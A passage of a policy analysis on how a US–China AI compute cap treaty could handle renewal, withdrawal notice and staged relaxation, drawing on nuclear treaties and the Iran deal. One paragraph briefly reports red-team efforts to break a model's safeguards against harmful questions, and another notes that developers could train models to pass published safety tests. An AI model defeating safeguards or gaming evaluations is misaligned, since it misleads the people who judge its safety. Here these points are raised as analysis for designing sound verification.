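### Whether a two-country limit could ignore China

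American officials defended the expiry mainly by pointing to China. New START limited the United States and Russia, but China had about 600 warheads in 2025, and the Pentagon expected it to have more than 1,000 by 2030. An arsenal large enough to deter Russia may be too small to deter both countries together. DiNanno said American diplomacy should address "the breakout growth of Chinese nuclear weapons stockpiles" and cover all Russian weapons, including the shorter-range ones that New START left out.

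Schneider (2026), in *No Extension of the New START Treaty?*, agrees with Trump's decision and quotes a further argument by Secretary of State Marco Rubio. Rubio said that Russia had stopped implementing the treaty in 2023, so the United States would have been binding only itself by keeping to the treaty's limits.

Critics reply that Washington could have sought separate talks with Beijing. The Arms Control Association's *The End of New START Requires A More Coherent Approach* says there is no sign that the Trump administration has proposed bilateral talks to China since 2025, and no reason it could not keep the limits with Russia in the meantime. Trump had said in January that he would make a deal with Russia without the Chinese. The Federation of American Scientists adds that larger American and Russian arsenals will make it harder to persuade China to accept limits.

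China has refused to join for now. Its disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, said the United States and Russia have "special and primary responsibilities" to cut first, and urged Washington to accept Putin's offer.

The American argument is a good reason to want a different treaty in the long run, but a weak reason to reject a single year of restraint. China could not have built an arsenal as large as America's in that year, and the United States could have kept preparing to load its missiles. Rubio's point is stronger, because without inspections or data the United States could not have been sure that Russia was complying.

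Both arguments could come up again at the end of a compute cap's term. A third country might have built up a large stock of chips while the United States and China kept theirs fixed, and whichever of the two felt more threatened would have a reason to let the cap lapse. China refuses nuclear limits because its arsenal is much smaller, and it could make the same objection to a freeze that left it with a seventh of America's compute.

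### How the Non-Proliferation Treaty became permanent

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) also had an end date, but its members removed it. The treaty recognizes five countries as nuclear powers and bars the other members from acquiring nuclear weapons. Some of those other countries, including Italy, were unwilling in the 1960s to give up the option permanently. Article X therefore provided for a conference 25 years after the treaty took effect in 1970. At the conference, a majority of members would decide whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods, but they could not choose to end it.

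This choice gave countries without nuclear weapons some leverage, and they used it when the conference met in New York in 1995. The United States and the other nuclear powers wanted an indefinite extension. Indonesia, Iran and several others proposed 25-year periods that would renew automatically unless a majority decided otherwise. Canada collected more than 100 sponsors for the indefinite option, already a majority of the 178 members. The conference president, Jayantha Dhanapala of Sri Lanka, then arranged a package that the members adopted without a vote. The treaty became permanent, and in return the nuclear powers accepted stronger reviews every five years, a list of disarmament goals including a ban on nuclear tests by 1996, and a resolution calling for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction.

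They have not delivered most of it. Governments finished a test ban treaty in 1996, but it has never entered into force, and the Middle East has no such zone. The review conferences continue, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty no longer depends on their results. The 2026 conference was the third in a row to fail, according to Nuclear Watch New Mexico.

The NPT continued past its expiry date partly because no single country could block the decision. In a compute cap between two countries, either could block an extension. It would be easier to copy the NPT's bargain, which exchanged permanence for promises. In 2033, China might agree to make a cap permanent if the United States promised to sell it more chips. If a later president broke that promise, China could no longer refuse to renew and would have to withdraw or accept the breach. Indonesia's renewable periods would have suited a country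 in that position better, because it could regularly review whether the other side had kept its word before renewing.

### The US–China science agreement

The United States and China have renewed agreements with each other before. The oldest example is the Science and Technology Agreement, which Jimmy Carter and Deng Xiaoping signed in January 1979, weeks after the two countries established diplomatic relations. It provides a framework for joint research by government agencies. The two governments normally renewed it every five years, and it would lapse unless both agreed to renew it.

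A group of House Republicans opposed the renewal due in August 2023. They argued that China's military could benefit from the research and asked the Biden administration to let the agreement end. The administration wanted to change the terms but needed time, so the two governments extended the agreement by six months, and in February 2024 by another six. The second extension ran out on August 27, 2024, with no new text agreed.

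The United States and China signed a five-year renewal on December 13, 2024, 108 days after the old agreement lapsed, and backdated it to August. The new agreement is much narrower, covering only basic research and excluding critical and emerging technologies, including AI and advanced chips. It also has a dispute procedure and stronger rules on sharing data and protecting researchers. The lapse rule helped the United States because American officials could threaten to walk away from an agreement that Beijing openly wanted to keep.

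The lapse did little harm, since scientists can resume a project after a few months. A lapse in a compute cap would matter far more if it also lasted 108 days. At Nvidia's current output, American companies could receive about 5 million H100-equivalents in that time, more than 40 percent of the current American stock. Huawei would make about 260,000. Not all of these chips would be running by the end of the lapse, but the two governments could not backdate a renewal without deciding what to do with them. If they let each country keep what it had installed, companies would learn to rush their orders during every lapse.

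### The trade truce

The trade truce that Trump and Xi agreed to in Busan, South Korea, took effect on November 10, 2025, for one year. It followed two 90-day truces earlier that year. Each government suspended some of its tariffs and controls, and China promised to buy American farm goods. When the year ended, the suspended measures would return unless the governments renewed the suspensions.

Treasury Secretary Bessent announced the two-month extension of the trade truce on September 23, 2026, almost seven weeks before the deadline. He wanted to see if the two countries could reach "a bigger deal as opposed to just a series of smaller things", as quoted in *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026). He also said China was buying the soybeans it had promised but had fallen short on other farm goods. Beijing said the two months would allow time to evaluate how both sides had carried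 out the arrangement, according to CNA's *China says US trade truce extension creates space to advance talks* (2026).

China put the extension into effect on November 9, the day before the truce was due to end, through separate announcements by its cabinet and two ministries, according to gCaptain's *China Extends US Trade Truce by Two Months* (2026). The announcements kept a 24 percent tariff on American goods suspended, left a 10 percent tariff in place, and extended waivers from export controls on certain critical minerals until January 10, 2027. The larger deal, which included tariff cuts on about $60 billion of trade, was still unfinished.

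During the year, American courts had also ruled that some of the tariffs behind the original bargain were invalid, and the Trump administration was planning to replace them under a different law. China warned that it might adjust its own tariffs in response. Since each side carries out the truce through its own domestic orders, either can change its part without amending a shared text. Renewal is therefore quick and requires no vote in Congress, but each government is also free to reinterpret the deal.

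The truce has survived a missed purchase target and a change in American law, probably because both countries would lose from its expiry. Tariffs would rise at once, and American manufacturers could lose access to Chinese minerals. A compute cap could expire without such losses, and the country that could build faster would welcome its end. Negotiators could give both countries something to lose by linking the cap to something they value. For instance, the United States could license certain chip sales to China only while the cap was in force. If the cap lapsed, China would lose the chips and American companies would lose the revenue. That would give Beijing more reason than Washington to renew, unless China offered something similar in return, such as minerals.

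### Deciding before the last day

Under a lapse rule, neither government has much reason to settle early, because threatening to let an agreement expire gives the most leverage just before the deadline. A late decision on tariffs mainly inconveniences importers, but a developer that does not know in mid-2032 whether a compute cap will end that December will probably prepare as if it will.

The treaty could set a deadline for the decision before the cap's term ends. If a cap ran until December 31, 2032, each government might have until the end of 2030 to object to another term, and if neither did, the cap would continue for a further fixed period. The Washington Naval Treaty also required two years' notice. A large American data center takes about two years to build, so the other country would have time to respond before the limits ended. However, the objecting country would have the same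 two years to prepare, and it would have known its own plans before the other country did.

Both governments would also have to decide on older information. At the end of 2030, they might not know whether Chinese memory factories would be producing at scale by 2033. Either could object just to keep its options open, which would set the treaty to expire before anyone had firmly decided to end it. Drafters can reduce this risk by letting a government take back its objection at any time before the last day.

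The treaty could also let the cap continue for up to six months past its end date while the two governments negotiated. It should allow this only once per term, since the country that gains from the cap could otherwise prolong it by drawing out the talks. If the Senate approved this extension along with the rest of the treaty, a president could use it without another vote. The clause would also need to keep inspectors in place throughout, which Putin's offer to observe New START's limits for an extra year did not do.

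## Writing the right to withdraw and the notice period

A country that wants to leave before the end of the term needs a withdrawal clause. The United States has used such clauses to leave three arms control treaties since 2001. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty is the most useful case for a compute cap. It required six months' notice, but the United States stopped observing its limits on the first day of that period.

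### What the clause has to settle

Drafters can let a party leave for any reason, as the Washington Naval Treaty did, or only for certain reasons. Most nuclear treaties use an "extraordinary events" clause, which lets the departing government decide whether such events have occurred. The INF Treaty, as published by FAS, also required the events to concern the treaty's subject and the notice to describe them.

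Under this formula, China could justify leaving a compute cap by citing a hidden American data center, or a new American chip so fast that capping the number of chips did little to limit computing power. It could hardly cite an arms sale to Taiwan. No court would check the claim, so the formula only restrains governments that care whether their withdrawal looks justified.

The treaty could instead list the events that justify leaving, such as a confirmed violation or a large training run in a country outside the treaty. The list would need careful wording, because if any large data center in an outside country justified leaving, Washington could cite one in Malaysia that Chinese companies rent, and Beijing could cite one in the Gulf that an American company runs.

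The clause must also specify who receives the notice. Some treaties require a departing country to inform the UN Security Council, which gives other governments a chance to step in. This would achieve little here, because the United States and China can each veto Council action. A compute cap should instead require written notice to the other government and to the inspectors, who would need to plan extra visits.

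| Treaty | Notice period | Who receives the notice | Exits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | 2 years | The US government, which informs the others | Japan (notice in 1934) |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) | 3 months | All parties and the Security Council | North Korea (2003, disputed) |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty | 6 months | The other party | United States (2002) |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 3 months | All parties and the Security Council | None |
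| INF Treaty | 6 months | The other party | United States (2019) |
| New START | 3 months | The other party | None, though Russia suspended it |

Under the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which no nuclear power has joined, a country must give twelve months' notice to withdraw. Unusually, if it is in an armed conflict when the notice runs out, it stays bound until the conflict ends. A similar rule in a compute cap would stop either side from leaving during a war over Taiwan, when both would most want to, so neither government is likely to accept it.

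### How the INF Treaty ended

Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty in December 1987. It banned all American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers, whether nuclear or conventional. The Soviet Union had been deploying missiles that could hit most of NATO's European members, and the United States had put its own in Western Europe in response.

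The INF Treaty had unlimited duration, but the right to inspect lasted only 13 years, until 2001. Each side could make 20 inspections a year at first and 10 a year toward the end. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*, American intelligence believes that Russia began secretly developing a banned cruise missile by the mid-2000s. Inspectors might have missed it even if inspections had continued, since they could visit only certain sites. Still, a compute cap with no end date should not have inspections that expire.

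Russia hid the missile's range by splitting the tests. The treaty allowed long flights from a fixed launcher if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft, so Russia flew it well over 500 kilometers from one. It then flew the same missile less than 500 kilometers from a mobile launcher. Together, the tests let Russia develop a mobile land-based missile with a banned range.

American officials had noticed suspicious activity by 2008. They raised it with Moscow in 2013 and accused Russia publicly in July 2014. Russia denied having such a missile. After the United States published the missile's Russian name, 9M729, in late 2017, Russia acknowledged it but said it flew less than 480 kilometers. The treaty's commission for such disputes met in 2016 and 2017 without resolving anything. Russia also complained that the Mk-41 launchers at an American missile defense site in Romania could fire banned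 cruise missiles.

President Trump announced on October 20, 2018, that the United States would leave the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. He cited Russia's violation and the absence of China, which had never joined and was expanding its own force of intermediate-range missiles. Russia could have ended its violation by destroying its 9M729 missiles, but it could not have resolved the complaint about China. A US–China compute cap would face the same risk that one party withdraws because of a third country's buildup, even if the other party complies.

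On December 4, the United States gave Russia 60 days to return to compliance. At a meeting in Geneva in January 2019, Russian diplomats reportedly offered to display the missile and demonstrate its range if the United States would show that the launchers in Romania could not fire cruise missiles. The Americans refused because looking at a missile does not prove how far it can fly. They insisted that Russia destroy it. On February 2, the United States suspended the treaty and gave six months' notice of withdrawal the same day. Vladimir Putin announced that Russia would suspend it too.

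### Six months that restrained almost nothing

The suspension released the United States from its obligations at the start of the notice period. In March, the Pentagon said it would start making parts for new land-based missiles. A spokesperson acknowledged that this work "would have been inconsistent with our obligations" before the suspension, according to CNN's *US begins work on new missiles* (2019). She added that the United States could still reverse the work if Russia complied by August.

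| Date | Status of the treaty | Preparations |
|---|---|---|
| December 2017 | In force | The United States announces research on land-based missiles, which the treaty allows |
| October 20, 2018 | In force; Trump says he will leave | |
| February 2, 2019 | Suspended; six months' notice begins | Putin orders preparations for a land-based version of a naval cruise missile |
| March 2019 | Second month of notice | The Pentagon says it will make missile parts and plans two tests |
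| August 2, 2019 | Ended | |
| August 18, 2019 | | The United States tests a formerly banned type of missile |

The United States waited until the treaty had ended before flying a missile, so the notice period delayed the test. But the United States had finished the slower work by then. Congress had approved $48 million for research the year before, and officials announced the August test in March (Taheran, 2019, *U.S. to Test INF Treaty-Range Missiles*). The missile was a version of the navy's existing Tomahawk, fired from a Mk-41 launcher (Dahlgren, 2019, *US Conducts Post-INF Ground-Launched Missile Test*). Russia had complained about launchers of this type in Romania.

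A country leaving a compute cap could do the same with less effort. It could accuse the other side of a violation, suspend the cap on the day it gave notice, and spend the next six months installing chips. Even without a suspension, it could order chips and build data centers, unless the treaty forbade this.

Banning suspension would be unfair to a country whose rival was cheating. If Russia had deployed a banned missile, as the United States and its NATO allies concluded, six months of full American compliance would have extended Russia's advantage. As a compromise, the treaty could let the injured country exceed the cap by the amount of the violation. If inspectors found 200,000 undeclared chips in China, the United States could add 200,000 of its own but would otherwise remain bound by the cap until the notice period ended. The inspectors should have to confirm the violation first. Otherwise,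 any government could escape the notice period by making an accusation.

### Deployments and moratoria since 2019

After the treaty ended, Putin promised not to deploy such missiles in any region until American ones arrived there. The United States and NATO rejected the offer because Russia had already deployed the 9M729. *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium* (Liang, 2025) reports that Putin suggested in October 2020 that Russia and NATO inspect each other's sites, and that Washington said in early 2022 it was willing to discuss limits. Those talks ended when Russia invaded Ukraine.

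American officials said in 2019 that the new cruise missile could be ready within 18 months, but the army first sent a launcher for it abroad in April 2024, to the Philippines. Russia used a new intermediate-range missile, the Oreshnik, against Ukraine that November. It dropped its moratorium on August 4, 2025, citing the American launchers in the Philippines and Australia. In December 2025, Ukraine's president said that Russia had almost finished moving the Oreshnik into Belarus, according to Arms Control Wonk's *How the INF Treaty died*.

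On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon canceled plans to send a missile battalion to Germany that year, according to EUISS, the European Union's security research institute. Four days later, American troops in the Philippines fired a Tomahawk at a target 600 kilometers away (Arms Control Today's *Intermediate-Range Missile Deployment in Doubt*). Around the end of August, the United States flew a launcher to Norway for a couple of hours during an exercise (NTB's *Russland kritiserer utplassering av amerikansk missilsystem i Trøndelag*). Russia's foreign ministry responded that such steps "reset to zero" the conditions for arms talks (Reuters' *Russia slams US dispatch of missile system to Norway* (2026)).

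Russia's promise therefore formally lasted six years, but nobody could verify it, and the two sides disagreed from the start about whether Russia was keeping it. A similar promise after a compute cap ended would be at least as hard to verify, and chips can be running within weeks of delivery if a data center is ready for them.

### The American exit from the ABM Treaty

The United States left the ABM Treaty in a more orderly way. This 1972 agreement with Moscow limited defenses against long-range missiles and also had unlimited duration. George W. Bush gave notice on December 13, 2001. Finke quotes his public explanation that the treaty made it harder to protect Americans from "future terrorist or rogue-state missile attacks". Bush cited a threat from third countries and did not accuse Russia of breaking the treaty.

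The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty ended on June 13, 2002, and two days later the United States broke ground on interceptor silos in Alaska. Putin called the U.S. decision to withdraw a mistake but did not dispute its legality. He and Bush signed a new treaty on nuclear arsenals during the notice period.

Six months' notice was enough for the US withdrawal from the ABM Treaty because missile defenses take years to build. The United States did not install its first interceptor in a silo until July 2004, and a few dozen interceptors could not have stopped Russia's thousands of warheads. Russia therefore had years to respond. In 2018, Putin presented several new nuclear weapons designed to get past American defenses and described them as an answer to the withdrawal. Withdrawal from a compute cap would give the other side much less time, because a developer with enough chips can complete a very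 large training run in a few months.

### How North Korea gave one day's notice

North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT on March 12, 1993, and the treaty requires three months' notice. After talks with the United States, North Korea suspended its withdrawal on June 11, a day before it would have taken effect. On January 10, 2003, it revived the old notice and declared that it would leave the treaty the next day. It blamed hostile American policy and a resolution by the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors it had expelled in December. It tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006.

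Many treaty members do not recognize North Korea's withdrawal. The United States still considers North Korea in violation, but the legal dispute has not made it give up its weapons.

This loophole is easy to close. The withdrawal clause should provide that a notice lapses when a government takes it back, and that any new notice must run for the full notice period. Otherwise, China could give a year's notice in 2029, cancel it after eleven months in exchange for concessions, and for the rest of the term keep the right to leave with one month's warning. The United States could do the same.

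### How much notice the other side needs

*How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) gives two reasons why withdrawal terms can make countries more willing to join a treaty. A right to leave lets them get out if circumstances change, and a long notice period protects them from another country's sudden exit.

Koremenos and Nau's *Exit, No Exit* (2010) analyzed notice periods in 86 international agreements. According to Finke, a four-month period is at the 28th percentile in their data, so about seven in ten of the agreements require longer notice. A drafter can use these figures to see what governments are used to accepting, but not to determine how much warning a country needs when its rival can start building as soon as the treaty ends.

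That depends on how quickly each side can act. The country that stays has to detect the preparations, decide what to do and build new capacity. It has the notice period to do this, plus however long the departing country needs after its release to draw level. The notice it needs is therefore:

months until it decides + months to build − months the departing country needs to draw level

Months until a decision are counted from the date of the notice, so the number is negative if the country decides before that date. The invented cases below assume that China leaves a cap on national totals, that Washington takes three months to decide once it knows, and that a large data center takes 24 months to build.

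| Invented case | Months from notice to decision | Months to build | Months China needs to draw level | Notice needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China has expanded its chip factories | 3 | 24 | 12 | 15 months |
| Inspectors also spot its preparations six months before the notice | −3 | 24 | 12 | 9 months |
| Nobody spots them, and China has stored chips ready to run | 3 | 24 | 6 | 21 months |

In the first two cases, early detection shortens the necessary notice by six months. Inspections of construction sites and chip orders can therefore partly replace a long notice period. A country that values its freedom to leave could offer more inspections in return for shorter notice.

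Three months may be too short for a decision, since Congress passed its largest naval expansion more than three years after the naval limits expired. However, American companies build most data centers and could start ordering equipment without a vote. They might also install it in buildings they already had, which would take much less than 24 months.

### Whether four months is enough

Finke recommends four months' notice for a different situation, in which a country outside the treaty, previously well behind, acquires enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit and starts building a data center for them. The members need to be free of the cap before that country can overtake them. Finke chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data center he found took about that long.

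In this scenario, the notice period hinders the threatened country, and the data center's construction time sets the longest notice that country can safely give. When China or the United States leaves to get ahead of the other, the notice period protects the country that stays, and construction time helps set the shortest safe notice. Four months can therefore be a sensible maximum in the first case but much too short in the second.

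Finke also assumes that the members cannot reliably predict when an outside country will expand its compute. If intelligence agencies could predict the expansion a year ahead, members could give notice earlier, and a longer notice period would do no harm. Construction could also get faster, especially if the treaty restricted smaller data centers, and even four months might then be too long.

If China withdrew today, four months' notice would be enough, because China could not catch up with the United States with its current chip production. In the first hypothetical case, four months would be far too short, because China would catch up 16 months after giving notice and the new American data centers would not open until 11 months after that.

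An American exit is a harder problem for China. Under a cap on individual training runs, the United States could combine chips it already had and begin a much larger run on the day the notice period ended. China has about a seventh as much compute, and at current production it could not build enough to match that run in four months or even four years. A longer notice period would give China time to bargain or to seek chips elsewhere, but it would not close the gap. Chinese negotiators should care more about how long the United States must stay in the treaty, and what obligations it has after leaving, than about the length of the notice period.

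These cases call for two notice periods. A party could leave with four months' notice if inspectors confirmed that a country outside the treaty was close to exceeding the cap. For any other reason, it would have to give 12 to 18 months' notice. Scher and colleagues also chose 12 months, but their draft would require the departing country to give up its large chip clusters. If both parties felt threatened by the same outsider, they could end the cap by consent without either notice period.

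If the notice period is as long as two years, a government that believes its security is at risk will probably not wait, and is more likely to look for a pretext to suspend the treaty, as Moscow accused Washington of doing in 2019. A two-year notice period would also make withdrawal from a five-year cap pointless after the third year, since the cap would expire first.

### Duties during the notice period and after exit

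A departing country normally remains fully bound until its notice period ends. *Exiting Custom* (Helfer, 2010) adds that the country must act in good faith and remains responsible for violations it committed before leaving. If China left after inspectors found hidden chips, it would still owe the United States whatever remedy the treaty provided.

Requiring full compliance with a compute cap during the notice period may not be enough, because the departing country could still openly prepare to exceed the cap after it leaves. The treaty could also require that country to report its chip orders, admit inspectors to building sites and meet the other side within 30 days.

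The agreement could also bar the departing country from starting new data centers during the notice period, while leaving the other side free to build. This would shift part of the burden of a withdrawal to the country that chose it. The ban would be unfair to a country that left because its rival had cheated, so it should not apply when inspectors have confirmed a violation by the rival.

Some duties can continue after a country withdraws. The Energy Charter Treaty protects existing investments for 20 years after a country leaves. A compute cap could keep inspectors in place for six months after withdrawal and require both sides to keep what their inspectors learned about each other's data centers secret permanently.

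The agreement would also need a rule for chips that the United States had sold to China under the deal. In 2009, the UN Security Council encouraged countries that export nuclear equipment to reserve the right to demand it back if the buyer withdrew from international inspections. Washington would want a similar right over its chips. This would bind only China, as the buyer. Beijing could reasonably ask for a refund on returned chips, and for the rule to lapse if the United States withdrew first.

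### Whether a president can leave without Congress

The casebook note *Treaty Exit* explains that international law lets each country decide who may end its treaties. The US Constitution gives the Senate a vote on joining a treaty but has no rule for leaving one, and in practice presidents have withdrawn from treaties on their own.

In December 1978, Jimmy Carter gave notice that he would end the American defense treaty with Taiwan, as part of establishing diplomatic relations with Beijing. Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued, in one of the main legal tests of a president's power to end a treaty. The Supreme Court dismissed the case a year later without deciding who has that power. In 2002, a federal judge also dismissed a suit by 32 House members over withdrawal from the ABM Treaty. Courts would very probably not block a president from leaving a compute cap under its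 withdrawal clause.

Congress had little influence over the INF withdrawal either. In 2017, the House passed a provision that would have released the United States from the treaty's ban if the president found that Russia was violating it, but the final law left this out. In November 2018, several senators proposed to withhold money for new missiles until the administration had, among other things, named an ally willing to host them. Their bill did not pass, and Trump gave notice without a vote in either chamber. Withholding money would be even less effective with a compute cap, because private companies pay for most American chips.

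Congress has tried to limit this power. A 2019 law required the president to notify Congress 120 days before leaving the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed unarmed surveillance flights. The Trump administration left without complying, and the Justice Department called the requirement unconstitutional. In 2023, Congress barred presidents from leaving NATO unless two-thirds of the Senate consents or Congress passes a law allowing it. Congress could do the same for a compute cap, though a president might ignore such a law and the courts might again refuse to decide.

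Putting the ceiling itself into American law would be a better assurance. The government would probably need legislation anyway to make companies obey the cap. If that law had its own end date, companies would still have to comply after a president withdrew, until the law expired or Congress repealed it. The law should lapse if China left or if inspectors confirmed a serious Chinese violation, because otherwise American companies would have to obey a ceiling that their Chinese competitors did not.

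Without such a law, China could not rely on the cap lasting its full term. A ten-year cap with twelve months' notice would guarantee China only twelve months of American restraint at any time, and the cap would have to survive at least two presidential elections. The United States left the Paris climate agreement under Trump, rejoined under Biden and left again in Trump's second term. With that precedent, China would have reason to demand its benefits early, for example by asking for most of the promised chips in the first two years. The United States would want to spread the deliveries over the whole term so that China had a reason to stay.

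Americans have similar reasons to doubt a long Chinese commitment. China's constitution gives the Standing Committee of its legislature the power to end important treaties, but that body follows the Communist Party leadership, so requiring it to vote would add little protection. China has no elections that could suddenly reverse its policy, but outsiders would have less warning if its leaders changed their minds.

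A period in which neither side may give notice of withdrawal could give both some confidence. The Paris Agreement barred withdrawal notices for its first three years and then required twelve months' notice. Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave, but it remained a member until November 2020. He also said it would immediately stop carrying out the agreement, which was easy because countries set their own targets under it. A compute cap would have a fixed number that inspectors could check, so a government that stopped complying during the first three years would be openly breaking the treaty.

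## Relaxing the cap in stages or on conditions

A country has less reason to leave a cap early if the limit loosens while the treaty is still in force. Drafters can schedule increases or let the limit rise once AI developers pass an agreed test. They can also start with a fixed cap and use its early years to write the tests, as Finke recommends. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran is the main example of limits meant to end in stages, though it broke down before most of them were due to end.

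### Schedules and tests

A cap with a single end date lifts every restriction at once. Raising the cap in stages spreads the change over several years, so companies can keep building and gain less from preparing for one particular day. Which country benefits depends on the steps. Suppose Country A starts with a ceiling of 100 units of compute and Country B with 40, and both ceilings rise every year for five years.

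| How the ceilings rise | Country A after five years | Country B after five years | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 20 units a year for each | 200 | 140 | 60 |
| By 20 percent a year for each | 249 | 100 | 149 |
| To a common ceiling of 200 | 200 | 200 | None |

Equal percentage increases would multiply A's lead by two and a half, though they sound fair. The United States, which is in A's position today, would probably propose them, and China would ask for the common ceiling. Equal additions are an obvious compromise. They would keep A's lead at 60 units, but A would have about 1.4 times as much compute as B, down from 2.5 times.

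A schedule for raising the limit on individual training runs also has to account for better training methods. If the limit doubled every year and methods improved threefold annually, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, the largest legal run would become six times as effective each year.

A cap scheduled to rise in 2032 will rise then even if safety research has stalled and AI is no safer. Making the rise depend on a safety test avoids this problem, but developers might never pass the test. Drafters can also combine a date with a test. The cap could rise at the earlier of the two, which guarantees a rise by the set date, or at the later, which prevents any rise until developers pass the test and the date arrives.

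| Rule for raising the limit | If developers pass the test in 2030 | If they never pass it |
|---|---|---|
| At the end of 2032 | End of 2032 | End of 2032 |
| When developers pass the test | 2030 | Never |
| Whichever comes earlier | 2030 | End of 2032 |
| Whichever comes later | End of 2032 | Never |

A country that wants a higher limit can get it under the "earlier" rule just by waiting, while the "later" rule lets a country keep the current limit just by continuing to dispute the test results.

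### How Finke grades the conditions

Finke judges possible conditions by four criteria. Accuracy is how well a condition tracks whether the risks have fallen, even when companies or governments try to manipulate it. Verifiability is whether everyone can tell that the condition has been met and trusts the evidence. A condition preserves sovereignty if it leaves governments a plausible way out if they change their minds about the risks. Precedent is whether similar conditions have worked in earlier agreements.

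The grades are Finke's own judgments.

| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI development project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
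| Better preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Tests written during a first phase | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

Some of these grades look generous. Finke gives the absence of incidents a medium grade for accuracy, yet he concedes that it may be weak evidence about the stronger systems that would follow a cap. A government that wanted to keep the cap could also cause incidents on purpose. One database he cites counted 370 AI incidents in 2025 and attributed 211 of them to malicious actors, so a few more would be easy to hide. If the treaty required a particular country to join the global project before the cap could end, that country could keep the cap in place by staying out.

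"Preparedness" covers safety research and society's ability to cope with problems such as cyberattacks and mass unemployment. It is the only condition with a high grade for accuracy. Finke considers accuracy the most important criterion, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent.

That ranking assumes governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s. If they were less worried, Finke expects them to care more about the other three criteria, and a fixed date does well on those. The two countries might also disagree about the ranking. Finke thinks a large American lead leaves more room for conditions that are accurate but hard to verify. China, being behind, would probably insist on a test it could check itself.

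### Asking experts whether alignment works

Finke and Scher et al. both suggest expert agreement on alignment methods as a possible condition for relaxing the cap. For example, a treaty could limit training runs to 10^26 operations and raise the limit to 10^27 once experts agree that these methods work.

The parties would first have to choose the experts, and Finke suggests they appoint a council. If Washington and Beijing each appointed four members and jointly chose a ninth, a rule requiring five votes would let the ninth member break any tie between the two sides. Both governments would fight over that seat, and either could keep it empty by refusing to agree on a candidate. If decisions needed seven votes, at least two members from each side would have to agree, so each government would have a veto as long as its appointees followed instructions.

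The council also needs a question it can answer. Governments could ask for the probability that unrestricted development would cause human extinction over the next 25 years. This is close to what they want to know, but the experts would largely be guessing. A government might also reject the answer because it worried more about unemployment than about rogue AI, or was willing to accept more risk than the council was. The council could more easily judge whether researchers had solved a fixed list of technical problems, but models might still be dangerous even if every problem on the list were solved.

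Finke describes several kinds of evidence that such a list could require. One is a mathematical proof that an AI system meets its safety requirements, which researchers might obtain by extracting the system's algorithms and checking them. Many developers treat this as unachievable, so a treaty that required it might never relax the cap. Another is a complete account of the concepts a model uses to produce its answers, but researchers have no agreed way to tell when one is complete.

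Adversarial testing is closer to current practice. In one trial that Finke describes, testers spent 3,000 hours trying to get a protected model to answer ten harmful questions, and none got it to answer all ten. In a public challenge, several people succeeded within five days. A council that relied on the first trial would have raised the limit because of a safeguard that outsiders could quickly break.

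The cap makes testing harder because researchers can study only the models that the treaty permits. A method that controls a model trained with 10^26 operations may fail on one trained with 10^27. Raising the cap in smaller steps would reduce this risk. Two increases of about threefold each would reach the same limit and allow another round of tests in between.

A company that wants a higher limit will train its models to pass the published test, whether or not this makes them safer. The council could make this harder by keeping part of the test secret. It is harder to stop governments from distorting the evidence. They can appoint optimists or pessimists, depending on whether they want the limit raised or kept. A government that wants it raised can also classify the results of failed experiments, while one that wants it kept can refuse on security grounds to let foreign experts examine its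 models, then object that the evidence is incomplete.

Delay in relaxing the cap helps the country whose computing power would grow more slowly without it. On current production figures, that is China, so China would have more reason to stall. This could reverse if Chinese factories overtook American supply in the 2030s. China would also gain from delay under a cap on individual training runs, because American companies already have more chips to combine in a single run.

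The treaty can discourage stalling. For example, the limit could rise by a quarter if the council gave no answer within six months, while a clear "no" would keep it where it was. This default would carry some risk, since the experts might be deadlocked because the evidence was poor.

### The staggered limits of the Iran deal

None of the treaties that Finke reviewed ends when its parties meet a specific test. The Iran deal, which he did not review, came close to using such a test to end some of its sanctions. In July 2015, Iran agreed with the United States, China, Russia, Britain, France, Germany and the European Union to limit its nuclear program in exchange for relief from sanctions. The agreement, the *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (E3/EU+3 and Iran, 2015), set limits lasting 8 to 25 years.

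Iran had more than 19,000 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium for reactor fuel or bombs. For ten years, the nuclear deal allowed it to enrich uranium with only 5,060 of its oldest model. For 15 years, Iran could enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent, far below weapons grade, and keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium. The table's dates come from The Iran Primer's *Timing of Key Sunsets in Nuclear Deal*, except the planned end date for the UN resolution, which comes from the deal itself.

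| Due date | What was due to end | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| October 2020 | UN embargo on conventional arms | Ended on schedule; returned in September 2025 |
| October 2023 | UN restrictions on missiles | Ended on schedule; returned in September 2025 |
| July 2024 | Some limits on advanced centrifuges | Iran was already exceeding the deal's limits |
| October 2025 | The UN resolution endorsing the deal | UN sanctions returned three weeks earlier |
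| January 2026 | Limit on the number of centrifuges | The deal had already collapsed |
| January 2031 | Limits on enrichment level and stockpile | |
| January 2036 | Monitoring of centrifuge production | |
| January 2041 | Monitoring of uranium mines and mills | |

Under the Iran nuclear deal, monitoring was supposed to continue for up to ten years after the limits ended. The deal also allowed preparation before use. After about eight years, Iran could make advanced centrifuges without rotors, the parts that spin, but had to store them under inspectors' monitoring. It could add rotors two years later. A compute cap could similarly let companies put up data center buildings and connect them to the grid before letting them install chips.

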